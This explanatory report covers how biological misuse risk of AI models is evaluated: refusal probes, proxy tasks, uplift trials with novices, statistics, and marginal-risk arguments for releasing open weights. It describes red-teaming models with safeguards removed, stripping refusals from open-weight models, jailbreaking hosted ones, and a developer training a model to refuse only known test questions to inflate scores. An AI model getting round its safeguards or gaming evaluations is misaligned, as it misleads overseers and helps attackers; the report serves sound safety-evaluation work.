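The government will still fund research that has the potential to lead to one of these outcomes if an independent body first confirms that it does not meet the definition of dangerous research. Under the policy, research has this potential if experts would expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", but a "substantial risk" of the same outcome rules out funding. The policy gives no figure for either, so reviewers will have to decide when a non-trivial likelihood becomes a substantial risk.

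Developers and evaluators can use the policy's terms, but a developer still has to write its own rules about which questions, explanations and designs a model should refuse. The policy covers laboratory work with biological agents, which does not include discussing a published paper, and it prohibits purely computational research only when a country, institution or person of concern is involved.

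### Why vaccine and surveillance research is hard to separate

Methods for making vaccines can also help someone produce a harmful virus, as SecureBio points out, and predictions of how a pathogen will evolve could reveal gaps in human immunity. A public health team and an attacker might therefore ask a model the same question about how a virus could escape a vaccine. The wording may not show that the team wants to update the vaccine in time.

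The 2024 policy listed work that normally fell outside its strictest category, including surveillance that does not enhance the pathogen, making and testing vaccines, and developing antiviral drugs against viruses already in circulation. Researchers still had to watch for unexpected results. The 2026 policy is more general. It does not prohibit the development of essential medical products, and a footnote says that the possible benefit of vaccines, drugs and other countermeasures should be weighed against the possible harm. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the health department's preparedness office, adds that the government does not intend to impede basic or applied research.

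The American Society for Microbiology says the policy's broad categories will make it harder to respond to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has argued for stricter controls, as saying that the policy's effects could range "from too permissive to too restrictive".

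The 2025 order gives some support to their concern. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that agencies suspended 40 projects that year, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the suspended work was on antibodies and had no direct link to a pathogen.

If specialists disagree about a full research proposal, a model that sees only one typed question will sometimes misjudge it. Evaluators can allow for this by testing both permitted and prohibited requests, as BioTIER does, and by leaving out requests on which their own specialists cannot agree. But models may behave least predictably on the requests left out.

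### Hazards in the requests, answers and grading key

A useful misuse probe has to resemble what an attacker would ask, because a model may refuse a crude question about making a virus more dangerous and then answer a precise technical one. But a precise question contains expert knowledge, since it identifies a problem an attacker would have to solve, and several hundred such questions can amount to an outline of the subject.

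The model's answers are hazardous if it complies and gets them right. The grading key, which contains the correct answers or the rules for marking them, can be more dangerous because specialists have checked it. Someone who stole the key would not have to work out which answers to believe, as they would with the model's.

Publishing this material can also invalidate the test. Later models may learn the questions from the web, a problem evaluators call contamination. These models could then score well from memory, or refuse only the exact wordings they have seen.

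OpenAI faced these problems when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the company's account of an exercise in which two experts in pandemic science tried to get non-public information about biological threats from a version without safeguards. They used short, open-ended prompts, as someone without specialist knowledge might when looking for ideas. OpenAI kept the details within the testing group and published only the experts' overall verdict, that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats. This is mildly reassuring about unskilled attackers but weak evidence about skilled ones, who would not rely on minimal prompts. It also depends on the judgement of two people.

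### One probe from start to finish

Suppose an institute has downloaded a new open-weight model and wants to know whether the model would help with one stage of enhancing a pathogen, and whether that help would be useful.

The institute should first ask what it would do differently after seeing a test's result. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include nine countries and the European Union, recommends in *Best Practice* deciding a test's purpose in advance and surveying existing tests before choosing one. If BioTIER already covers the subject, the institute can apply to use it instead of writing another hazardous question. If the model fails harmless tests of the same skill even with its refusals removed, a dangerous version of the test may add nothing.

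If the institute still needs a new probe, one specialist drafts it and others check that it is realistic and belongs in the prohibited category. The reviewers should also check for unnecessary detail, since a general description of the goal may be enough to show whether the model refuses.

The institute can then test refusal and capability separately. To test refusal, it has to ask about the real subject, because a well-trained model has no reason to decline a harmless request. The gpt-oss model that Wallace and colleagues tested, for example, seldom refused harmless tasks. To test how good the model's help would be, the institute can use a proxy task, such as planning a similar experiment on a harmless organism. Only the proxy task needs an answer key, and that key is harmless. For the hazardous request, the institute records only whether the model agreed to help.

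Sequitur Research tested GPT-6.2 Astra on an elaborate proxy task. According to the system card that Turner quotes, the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory, a task representing several weeks of work. The model designed the experiment, operated instruments, handled samples, recovered from mistakes and interpreted the data, and nobody guided it once a run had started. SecureBio's ReproBAIT tests whether an AI agent can rebuild published AI tools for biology using the scientific papers about them.

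The institute runs both parts of its probe on a secured machine with no internet connection, which rules out some realistic conditions, such as web browsing. A model that browses the web sends its search terms to outside companies, so the institute should allow browsing only for the proxy task, or give the model a stored collection of pages. The staff who operate the machine do not need to read the requests.

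Models can respond differently each time, so a single refusal proves little. If a model answers a request with probability q, and each attempt is independent, the chance that it refuses n times in a row is (1 − q)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit on q:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the model refuses all of ten attempts, it could still plausibly answer up to 26% of the time. If it refuses all of 100 attempts, that limit falls to 3%. Extra attempts can reuse the same questions, but each one may produce another hazardous answer. The institute can reduce this risk by cutting off every answer after a few sentences, though it may then mistake an evasive reply for a helpful one.

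Software can do most of the grading, so that fewer people read the answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends checking automated grades against human judgement on a representative sample. For 1,000 answers, a specialist might read 50. The grading model, which could be another open-weight model, should run on the same secured machine, because using a hosted model would send the answers to another company, whose filters might block them anyway.

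After the evaluation, the institute has to decide whether to keep the model's answers. Deleting them removes a hazard, but it also removes evidence that the institute would need if someone later questioned the grades. Deletion is easier to justify for an open-weight model because the institute can keep the weights, settings and encrypted questions and regenerate the answers if necessary, although differences between machines may change some of them.

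The institute then publishes the number of requests and attempts, the share refused, and the score on the proxy task, but not the text. It should also explain how refusals affect each score. SecureBio, for example, left refused questions out of the calculation when it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on a test of practical virology knowledge, compared with 21.6% for experts. SecureBio notes that such a score does not represent the help available to users when all the safeguards are on. For an open-weight model, though, this score is the more relevant one.

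### Rules for question sets and staff

SecureBio gives BioTIER only to AI developers and verified biosecurity researchers, on request. Developers need to see where their models fail, but a developer with the questions could train a model to refuse exactly those, raising its score without making it much safer. Evaluators can guard against this by withholding some questions.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science likewise advises keeping questions, answers or both private to reduce contamination. OpenAI used unpublished results for the same purpose in Bio-Probe, which tests whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. Turner reports that OpenAI collected 21 experimental results from seven academics who had not yet shared them publicly. A model is unlikely to have seen these results during training. But the test is small, and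 this protection ends once the academics publish.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists staff controls used in other industries, including accounts that expire automatically, records of who opened which file, non-disclosure agreements, personnel screening, and giving people only the information their role requires. The paper proposes these controls to protect developers' secrets when outsiders test a model, but they would work equally well for a set of hazardous questions.

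SecureBio also reviews its work against AEF-1, a standard for transparent independent assessments. It links to a taxonomy from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to explain what pre-release testing is. The International Network's guidance excludes safeguard tests, including tests of refusals, so it does not cover the most hazardous requests. An institute that relied on it would have to adapt rules written for less dangerous tests.

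### Testing an open model in private

When outsiders test a hosted model, their questions pass through the operator's servers. The operator may store the questions, and its filters may wrongly flag the tester as an attacker. Z.ai, for example, could in principle have recorded SaferAI's questions to GLM-5.2, but it could not see CAISI's, because CAISI ran a downloaded copy.

This advantage is smaller with the largest models. An institute that cannot afford the hardware for a model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro has to rent it and trust the company that owns the machines.

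Private testing also prevents the developer from noticing misconduct by the tester. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could misuse a version of a model that does not refuse. If the model is hosted, its operator can look for requests that go beyond the agreed test and close the account. With a private copy, an employee could collect dangerous answers without anyone outside the institute knowing. A person with no institution could do the same and claim to be doing safety research.

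The institute can adopt the controls that a developer would otherwise impose, such as requiring a second person to approve each test and letting an outside body inspect the records. The test questions need more protection than the model, because outsiders can already download the model but not the questions.

### Whether harmless tasks predict dangerous ones

The argument for proxy tasks is that harmless and dangerous experiments require many of the same skills. Finding a mistake in a protocol, for instance, often takes similar reasoning whatever the organism. SecureBio made a similar argument when it warned that GPT-6.2 Astra's help with a harmless DNA sequence might also work for a harmful one. A model could still do well on one kind of experiment and badly on the other.

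Proxy tasks are less reliable when a model has gaps in its knowledge. For example, a test that used only harmless proteins would have overestimated how well Maiwald and colleagues' filtered models handle viral proteins. Proxy tasks can also underestimate a model that someone has trained specifically on the dangerous subject, because a general task might not reveal the improvement.

To check how well a proxy works, a small, trusted group could give several models both the proxy task and a restricted test on the real subject, and see whether the models rank in the same order. If they do, other evaluators could use the proxy alone with more confidence. When a test does not measure an ability directly, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks for evidence that the two are related. It also warns that automated grading can lead evaluators to favour whatever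 is easy to score.

Even a proxy that ranks models correctly may not show how dangerous they are. OpenAI has not yet set a threshold for a concerning result in the simulated laboratory. A low score is easier to interpret than a high one if the evaluators removed the model's refusals and gave it good tools. A model that cannot complete the harmless version under those conditions probably cannot complete the dangerous one either, unless it was specially trained on the subject.

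### Whether anyone can check a secret test

Scientists trust a result more when someone else has repeated the work, and outsiders cannot repeat a test without its questions. If the questions are kept secret, an evaluator could write poor ones, grade the answers badly or choose questions that give the result it wants, and readers would have no way to tell.

Other specialists can still check a test that the public cannot see. A second institute with approved access to BioTIER can run it on the same model and compare the refusal rates. Evaluators can also publish how they chose and reviewed the questions, the settings they used, and a few harmless examples. Before the test, they can publish a cryptographic hash of the question file, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single word. An inspector who later saw the questions could use the hash to confirm that nobody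 had replaced them after seeing the results.

Open weights remove another obstacle to replication. Charnock and colleagues consider lasting access to the same model version important for independent replication. Operators often change hosted models, but two institutes that download the same weights know they are testing the same model. A BioTIER refusal rate for an open model should count for more than the verdict from OpenAI's two experts, because another approved group can reproduce the rate.

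## Uplift and how it is measured

Uplift is how much more a person achieves with a model than with the other resources available to them. A model that answers dangerous questions correctly gives no uplift to someone who could have found the same answers with a search engine, but it could give a lot to someone who would otherwise have got stuck. To measure uplift, researchers have to compare the results of people who attempt a task with the model to those of similar people who attempt it without the model.

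### Differences and ratios

Let p₁ be the share of people who succeed with the model, and p₀ the share who succeed without it. Researchers express uplift in two ways:

difference = p₁ − p₀

ratio = p₁ ÷ p₀

Uplift can look very different depending on whether it is reported as the ratio of success rates with and without the model or as the difference between them. Suppose a model raises the success rate from 0.1% to 0.4% on a hard task and from 40% to 60% on an easier one. The ratio is 4 for the hard task and 1.5 for the easier one. But if 1,000 people try each task, the model adds 3 successes on the hard task and 200 on the easier one. The ratio is also unreliable when very few people succeed without the model, and undefined when none do.

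A benchmark score describes the model alone, so it doesn't measure uplift. Comparing the score with an expert's doesn't solve this, because p₀ depends on what a person could achieve with the internet, not on what an expert remembers. Some papers use "uplift" more loosely. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) applies the word to changes in benchmark results under different safeguards, and states that these changes do not measure human ability or biological risk.

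Uplift is only one part of overall risk. An attacker needs a motive and materials, and has to make, test and release a biological agent. If these steps are independent, the chance of a successful attack is the product of the chances at each step. A model that raises the chance at one step from 10% to 20% then doubles the chance of the whole attack, but if the remaining steps together succeed only 1% of the time, that chance rises from 0.1% to 0.2%. Overall risk also depends on how many people try, which a model might change. Steph Guerra of RAND asks whether a model could motivate someone to cause harm. Guerra also says the risk is very hard to test from end to end, so researchers rely on "snapshots" of single steps.

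### What each kind of evidence can show

The table lists five kinds of evidence, from the weakest to the strongest as a guide to uplift.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Whether the model knows relevant facts | Whether a person could use the facts, or find them elsewhere |
| Troubleshooting tests | Whether the model can explain a failed experiment from a written description | Whether a novice would describe the problem properly and carry out the repair |
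| Agent tasks with biological tools | Whether the model can do a computer-based step itself | Whether the result works in a laboratory |
| Trials with people at computers | Whether people do better with the model than with the internet alone | Whether they could do the physical work |
| Laboratory trials | Whether people complete physical work more often with the model | Motive, materials and the later steps of an attack |

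Stronger evidence about uplift takes longer and costs more to produce. A developer can test a new model on a set of questions in a day, while the largest laboratory trial lasted eight weeks and its results appeared six months after it ended. The best evidence therefore tends to concern older models.

### Which biology benchmarks still tell models apart

Open-weight models now do very well on knowledge and troubleshooting questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives results for 13 of them on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, 100 questions from SecureBio about practical laboratory work with dangerous pathogens. A model gets credit only if it picks every correct statement and no incorrect ones. The models scored from 48.3% to 61%, while a score of 31% is already above the median for expert biologists. Beam scored highest, but only one percentage point separated the top five.

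A benchmark can no longer rank the leading models once they all score almost the same. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that all the benchmarks with clearly published methods quickly reached this point. It adds that benchmarks almost always miss many of the complexities of real work, so it is hard to know what high scores imply about danger.

Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, studied individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks. Their RAND study used item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates how able each test-taker is and how difficult each question is. In a common version of the method, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

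1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. When θ is far above b, the chance is close to 100% for every good model, so the answer provides almost no information.

Ellison and colleagues found that many benchmark tasks no longer distinguish between models, but some difficult ones still do. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real-world risks. An average over a whole benchmark can hide this progress because it includes many questions that every model gets right. The idea that these difficult tasks predict harm is still a theory, which only studies with people can test.

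### Agents that use biological tools

Some models can do a step of the work themselves, which changes what a novice needs to know. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) describes how an agent might choose a specialised biology program for a user, explain how it works, operate it, and interpret the results.

RAND tested the early stages of this process in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), which compared seven models, three of them open-weight (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6). The agents first had to name the best program for a given function, such as designing a protein. When they chose from a list of 53 programs, six of the seven were right more than 80% of the time, and open-weight and hosted models did about equally well. All the models did worse when the question described a realistic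 research scenario, though those questions may simply have been harder.

The agents then had to operate two programs, one that predicts which mutations help a virus escape the immune system and one that designs proteins. Most could, but not every time. They often failed because they mishandled data or made mistakes while working without supervision. Giving them more biological information did not reliably help, which suggests that even a user who knows biology well might not know how to get an agent past these problems.

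These were demonstrations. Lee and colleagues did not check whether the designed proteins would work, and a real design project would involve further steps, such as filtering the candidates. They also tested no people, so the study does not show how often a novice would have managed the task without an agent. It does show that inexperience with these programs is becoming a weaker barrier, with open models as much as with hosted ones.

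Some computer-based results hold up in a laboratory. In *ABC-Bench*, all the tested agents beat the median expert at three tasks, including programming a laboratory robot. In three experiments, a real robot ran scripts written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high and assembled DNA with the expected sequences. However, a novice working by hand might not follow instructions as exactly as the robot did.

### Why a trial needs an internet-only group

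An early study of open-weight models shows the problem with measuring uplift without a proper comparison. For *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) organised a hackathon about obtaining and releasing a historical pandemic virus. Participants put openly malicious questions to two versions of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, one of them modified to stop refusing. The study concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models would spread the ability to acquire such viruses, however well developers safeguarded the models.

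Comparing the two versions could show how much the refusals mattered, but not uplift, because no group attempted the task with only the internet. If a participant learned something important from the modified model, a search engine might have supplied it just as quickly, especially since scientists had already published research on recreating the virus. The warning that safeguards on open weights are easy to remove has held up well, but the experiment could not support the prediction about future models.

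In a RAND study published in 2024, fifteen teams wrote plans for a biological attack, some using a language model and the internet and others only the internet, and experts judged whether the plans were feasible. According to *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, the two sets of plans were statistically indistinguishable, and none was viable. But with so few teams, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

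Later trials using computer-based tasks have found larger differences. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices who had access to models with novices who had only the internet. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that the novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate across eight sets of tasks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares published uplift studies, also lists a controlled trial in which the ratio was 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for the weaker Claude Sonnet 4. It calls these two figures descriptive, so they come without a test of whether chance could explain them.

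The two trials are good evidence that models from 2025 helped people with written and computer-based work. The ratio of 4.16 measures correct answers, so it does not mean that a novice with a model is four times as likely to produce a pathogen.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of physical laboratory work, which ran in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use only the internet.

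Participants had 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus they used was harmless and common in research. The three central tasks, which the paper calls the core sequence, were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

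The table shows the results for the core sequence and for growing cells, the task on which the groups differed most clearly.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 |
| Grew cells successfully | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 1.25 |
| Grew cells successfully, counting only people who attended at least 35 sessions | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 |

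Before the trial, the researchers chose completion of the core sequence as the main outcome, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. For growing cells, the difference was close to significant among all participants (P = 0.059) and significant among regular attenders (P = 0.025). These figures need some caution because the researchers tested only for an improvement and compared several tasks, which makes a chance finding more likely. The group with models also grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and a larger share of that group got through each of 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked across the tasks.

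Participants' experience helps explain why the models did not make more of a difference. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. Novices also struggled to recognise wrong answers. In the DNA task, people who used the models ordered materials sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones, because the models often recommended incorrect sequences and materials. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells.

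Newer models might remove some of these obstacles. In the Beam report's tests, 11 of the 13 open models designed valid DNA fragments for all ten targets at least once, although nobody checked those designs in a laboratory. Better designs could reduce the kind of error that held people back in 2025, but a novice would still have to learn to handle cells.

### What nine successes can settle

Only nine of the 153 participants completed the core sequence. If two more people in the group with models had succeeded, that group would have had the higher success rate, 7.8% compared with 6.6%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates is 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with the models cutting the success rate by three-quarters, having no effect, or more than doubling it.

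Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish, 18.8% of the internet group (about 14 people) and 40.4% of the group with models (about 31). At the low success rates observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, equivalent to a rise from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, to about 17%. By the standard formula for comparing two percentages, a trial would need about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate itself, from 6.6% to 13.2%.

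The researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the true effect is positive. For the core sequence, the same model gave a ratio of 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35).

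This estimate is more informative than the nine successes, but it deserves less confidence than a preplanned analysis because the researchers designed it after the main result. Its upper limit is probably the most useful part. A modest benefit seems more likely than none for novices using mid-2025 models, but a fourfold effect on laboratory tasks, similar to the one Zhang and colleagues found on computer-based tasks, seems unlikely.

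The trial also covers only some of the people who might misuse a model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

### Whether models already raise the risk

Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models released in 2024 could already guide a motivated person to develop a biological weapon. They think most safety assessments underestimate this risk because the assessments rely on inadequate benchmarks and assume that an attacker needs tacit knowledge, meaning skills that are learned by practice and not easily put into words.

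Their main example against the importance of tacit knowledge is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemistry to make a bomb. They also conversed with three models, including the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, and judged that all three gave accurate guidance for producing a live virus from commercially made DNA.

The conversations are evidence that the models could supply relevant information, but they do not measure uplift. No novice tried to follow the guidance in a laboratory, and no comparison group worked without a model. The bomb-maker succeeded before such models existed, which shows what a determined person can do without one. If written instructions are enough, published papers and videos may be enough too. In that case p₀ is higher than many people assume, and the danger could be greater even though the uplift from a model is small.

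Hong and colleagues' results partly support the argument about tacit knowledge. Very few people in either group completed the whole sequence, even though accurate instructions were available, so something other than access to information limited them. But more than half of the internet-only group succeeded in growing cells, which is supposed to depend on skills that people learn from a mentor.

The null results do not refute Brent and McKelvey either. The 2024 study was small, and the laboratory trial could easily have missed a doubling. Both also tested ordinary participants for a limited time, whereas the bomb-maker was unusually determined. The evidence supports a modest benefit better than it supports Brent and McKelvey's stronger claim, but it comes from average novices, and an attacker might be far from average.

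### How safeguards change the result

A trial measures a model together with whatever safeguards are in force. Suppose safeguards prevent a share s of participants from getting any useful help, and those people do as well as they would have without the model. The measured difference is then

(1 − s) × (p₁ − p₀)

If 5% of people succeed without the model and 15% would succeed with its full help, the difference is 10 percentage points. If safeguards stop 80% of participants from getting that help, the measured difference would be only about 2 points. A trial would need about 2,200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, compared with about 140 for the full 10 points. A small trial of a well-protected hosted model would therefore probably detect no difference, and readers might conclude that the model can't help.

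Someone who has removed an open-weight model's refusals could get most of the 10 points, so a null result for a hosted model that refuses is weak evidence about an open model of similar ability. Refusals can affect results even on harmless tasks. Mahato found that Claude Opus 4.8 refused about a third of legitimate biology questions, while Gemini 3.5 and o4-mini refused none. In RAND's study of biological tools, hosted models often refused or had their requests blocked when a task involved viral proteins.

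One solution is to give a third group a version of the model without refusals. Comparing this version with the internet shows how much the model can help, and comparing it with the normal version shows how much of that help the safeguards prevent. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists a 2024 Anthropic trial of 30 experts in three groups, which used both the normal Claude 3 and a version trained only to be helpful. The trial found no significant uplift.

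Safeguards probably had little effect on the result in Hong and colleagues' trial, because the developers had switched off their safety classifiers and the tasks were harmless. This makes the trial more relevant to open models, although it used hosted ones. But nobody had trained the models further in biology, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and participants had no software built to guide them through the work. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. Since open models trail hosted ones by only months, the best open models of late 2026 are probably also stronger than the models in the trial.

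### A trial with two open-weight models

Reflection, the developer of Beam, ran a later trial that used only open-weight models. Reflection gave 20 people without a scientific education five hours to write a laboratory plan for recreating a historical pandemic virus. Ten used a pre-launch version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3. They could use no other source, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. A specialist marked each plan against 14 criteria. The designers left several important steps out of the criteria so that the marking scheme itself would not be hazardous.

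The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi K3 users scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56. Without this person, the group's average would have been about 1.1.

Reflection acknowledges that the sample was small and the difference was not statistically significant, yet it concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". The trial cannot support that conclusion because it had no internet-only group. Comparing Beam with an existing model helps in deciding whether to release Beam, but it does not show how much either model adds to what novices can do with a search engine. Ten people are also too few to rule out rare successes.

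The person who scored 56 may matter more than the averages, because an attacker does not have to be typical. If one novice in ten could get that far in five hours, the median score of zero would not be very reassuring. The high score could also reflect that person's own ability or luck, and only a larger trial with an internet-only group could tell these explanations apart.

Beam's users may have scored lower than Kimi K3's partly because Beam refused some of their requests. Beam refuses far more of BioTIER's dangerous requests than Kimi K3 does, and Reflection's account of the trial does not mention removing refusals from either model. Any difference due to refusals would disappear once someone modified the weights to remove them.

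On SecureBio's test of knowledge about laboratory work with pathogens, Beam and Kimi K3 scored 61% and 60%, about twice the expert reference, but 17 of the 20 people who used the models wrote plans that scored zero. Reflection says it is in the early stages of running laboratory trials for more capable models.

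## Marginal risk and the decision to release

Reflection's comparison of Beam with Kimi K3 reveals little about uplift, but it is relevant to marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already allow. In symbols,

marginal risk = R(with the release) − R(without it)

Absolute risk is the total risk with the model released, and marginal risk is the amount the release adds. If the yearly chance of a man-made pandemic is 1% without the release and 1.1% with it, the absolute risk is 1.1% and the marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points.

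Uplift can be large even when marginal risk is close to zero. If two open-weight models are equally good at biology, the second one released gives a novice as much uplift over a search engine as the first did. But the novice could already download the first, so releasing the second adds almost no risk.

### Where the idea comes from

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a method for judging open models by their marginal risk. An analyst names the threat, describes the existing risk and defences, looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, assesses how easily defences could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. One of the six was the 2023 hackathon on pandemic viruses, which had no comparison group using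 only the internet.

They also found that the marginal risk depends on the kind of misuse. In early 2024 they judged it to be low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models. They judged it to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open models had made these much easier to produce. Some of the paper's contributors worked for organisations that release or distribute open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, but the second finding went against those organisations' interests.

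In July 2024 the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, adopted the idea in a report on open weights. It counted a risk as marginal only if the risk met three conditions:

- it is greater with open weights than with hosted models;
- it is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, or from less powerful AI models;
- it comes from future open models, over and above those already released.

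A risk has to pass all three comparisons, so NTIA in effect measures a new model against the most dangerous existing alternative, which makes a small estimate of marginal risk likely. The agency concluded that the government should not restrict open weights, according to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). But the conclusion rested partly on a lack of evidence. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency as finding it "extremely difficult" to quantify marginal risks and benefits. NTIA also acknowledged that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after the dangerous model was public.

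### The argument for release

A developer who relies on marginal risk reasons roughly as follows:

1. People can already get similar help from models and tools that nobody can withdraw.
2. The new model is only slightly better at giving that help.
3. Releasing it will therefore do little extra harm.
4. The benefits of the release outweigh that harm, so the developer should go ahead.

The step from the second premise to the third assumes that a small rise in a test score means a small rise in harm. That may be wrong if the new model succeeds at the one task that all earlier models failed. Models with the same score can also differ in ways that matter to an attacker, and Wallace and colleagues mention how easy a model is to run and fine-tune and how often it makes things up. Many more people can run a model that fits on one chip than one with the same score that needs eighteen.

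The fourth premise often involves an inconsistent comparison. If users can already download a model that is nearly as good, the new release adds little benefit as well as little harm. A developer cannot fairly compare the total benefits of open models for science and business with the slight extra harm of one more model. NTIA avoided this mistake by defining marginal benefits in the same way as marginal risks. Kapoor and colleagues state that their method is not a complete guide to release decisions, partly because it includes no way to weigh these benefits and risks against each other.

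### How OpenAI and Moonshot used it

OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss relied partly on this argument. Wallace and colleagues say they gave more weight to comparisons with existing models than in earlier releases because a developer can do so little after publishing weights. The modified gpt-oss performed slightly better than other open models in biology, and they judged the marginal risk small. They also relied on their judgement that the model was below OpenAI's High level, and they advised other developers to consider both marginal and absolute risk.

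Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI compared its model with "a moving target". They point out that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations, and that anyone releasing a model after that could use those models as the baseline. They also criticise the lack of external oversight. That criticism is mostly fair, because METR and the other outside reviewers commented on OpenAI's methods but had no say in the release.

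According to The Indian Express, Moonshot aims not to release weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and it filtered Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data for this reason. If "frontier" means the best that any model can do, including hosted ones, this rule would rarely stop a release, because open models trail hosted ones by months. The rule is much stricter if "frontier" means the best that any open model can do. Moonshot's behaviour suggests the stricter meaning, since the filtering moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another open model, to below it on Moonshot's own test.

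Under either reading, other developers set the limit. Each time one of them releases a stronger model, Moonshot can release a stronger one too. The rule is also only an aim, and it covers cyber capability but not biology.

### Choosing the baseline

How much cyber risk Kimi K3 appears to add depends on which models it is compared with. The trade news site Forkast reports scores on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting flaws in the software that runs code inside web browsers. Kimi K3 scored 32%, GLM-5.2, an existing open model, scored 24%, and leading American hosted models averaged 76.2%. K3's developer could cite the 44-point gap below the hosted models and describe the release as well short of the frontier, while a critic could cite the 8-point lead over GLM-5.2 and call it a large step for open models. That lead is uncertain because ExploitBench has only 41 tasks, according to CAISI's evaluation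 of K3, published by its parent agency, NIST. Eight points is worth about three tasks.

Suppose a new open-weight model, with its refusals removed, scores 60 on a test of dangerous biology skills.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Apparent increase |
|---|---|---|
| A novice with a search engine | 25 | 35 |
| The best existing open model as released, which refuses most questions | 10 | 50 |
| The same open model with its refusals removed | 57 | 3 |
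| The best hosted model with its safeguards | 15 | 45 |
| The same hosted model without its safeguards | 72 | −12 |

The right baseline for marginal risk is the best alternative an attacker could get. For a capable attacker, this is usually an open model with its refusals removed, because people share such copies soon after a release. This baseline also gives one of the smallest increases in measured risk, so a developer who relies on it should modify the rival model and measure the result rather than assume it would do just as well as the new one.

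Hosted models are harder to assess because what an attacker can get from them depends on how well jailbreaks work. In the example, the attacker gets between 15 and 72 from the hosted model. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that hosted models are safe just because an operator controls them. OpenAI made the opposite assumption, that attackers could get as much from o3 as from a version that did not refuse. This was plausible in August 2025, but it becomes less plausible as safeguards on hosted models improve. A developer who makes the same assumption today may be counting an ability as already available when most attackers cannot get it.

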